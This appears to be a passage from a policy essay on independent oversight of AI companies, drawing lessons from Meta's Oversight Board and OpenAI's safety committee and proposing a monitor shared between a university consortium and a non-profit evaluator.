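The Board's funding is relatively secure. Meta pays into a trust that it cannot revoke and has now funded the Board through 2028, according to *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* by Carozza, the Board's co-chair. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that, by the Board's own count, Meta agreed to at least some changes in 75% of cases.

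By contrast, Harvard researchers found a specific public response to only 14% of the significant risks that outside evaluators reported publicly. The two figures measure different things, and "at least some changes" may include small ones. Still, Meta has promised to answer the Board, while AI companies usually make no such promise to evaluators. A duty to reply is a small burden on a company and gives outsiders a commitment to hold it to.

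The Board has been less successful when the stakes were highest. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its moderation rules without asking the Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* quotes the coalition's complaint that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". Resignation by the Board's members would have made the protest clear, but it would also have ended the Board's binding rulings for individual users. An AI monitor's contract should therefore list the decisions that a company may not take without consulting the monitor, such as removing a safeguard or giving a new model to all users. Otherwise the company could consult the monitor only on small matters.

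Board decisions can also take months, which may be tolerable for a disputed post but would be too slow when fraudsters are already using a model.

Several Board members now offer AI companies lessons from their experience. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call for independent oversight before disaster strikes in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Yoshino discusses the argument further in a podcast, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), which describes overseers who are independent and representative and apply standards from outside the company. Nossel (2026) also draws on her time on the Board to consider what AI oversight would need in *Tying Tech to the Mast*. The Board then addressed developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).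 Its members know better than most how a company treats its overseers, but they also have an interest in persuading AI companies, since work for other companies would bring the Board credibility and new money.

A committee of a company's own directors can have more power than any of these bodies. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. Its requests for more data had delayed other releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Outsiders don't know when or why these delays happened, and Just Security criticises the committee for keeping its decisions private. A university monitor would have little power to delay a release but would be free to explain publicly why it wanted a delay. Both would be more useful if they could talk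 to each other.

### Splitting the work

No single host in the table is strong on everything, so it makes sense to divide the job. A university consortium could supply the board, the statisticians and the archive, while a non-profit evaluator such as METR provided most of the technical staff. The government would guarantee access. The policy writer Anton Leicht similarly wants the US government to empower outside evaluators to investigate incidents and oversee companies' safety practices.

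Splitting the work would let the monitor start sooner, because the university would need to hire perhaps eight technical people instead of 36. The total cost would fall much less than the university's headcount, since somebody would still have to pay the evaluator.

The board could end up knowing only what the evaluator tells it, much as academics on company-run drug trials often depend on the sponsor's analysis. The university's eight staff should therefore have their own access to the company's systems and repeat a random selection of the evaluator's checks each month. The consortium should also hold the levy and pay the evaluator from it, so that the evaluator answers to the board and the board can replace it without asking the company.

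A company could undermine the arrangement by admitting the evaluator but shutting out the university's staff, perhaps on security grounds. The contract should treat the two as a single monitor, so that excluding either would be a breach of contract. Companies might accept this joint monitor more readily than a new institution, because some have already given METR access.

The split also helps if one partner fails. If the evaluator lost its donors or its best people left for an AI company, the university would still have the records, the contract and the board, and could hire another team. If politicians forced the university out, the evaluator could keep working while the other consortium members found a new host.
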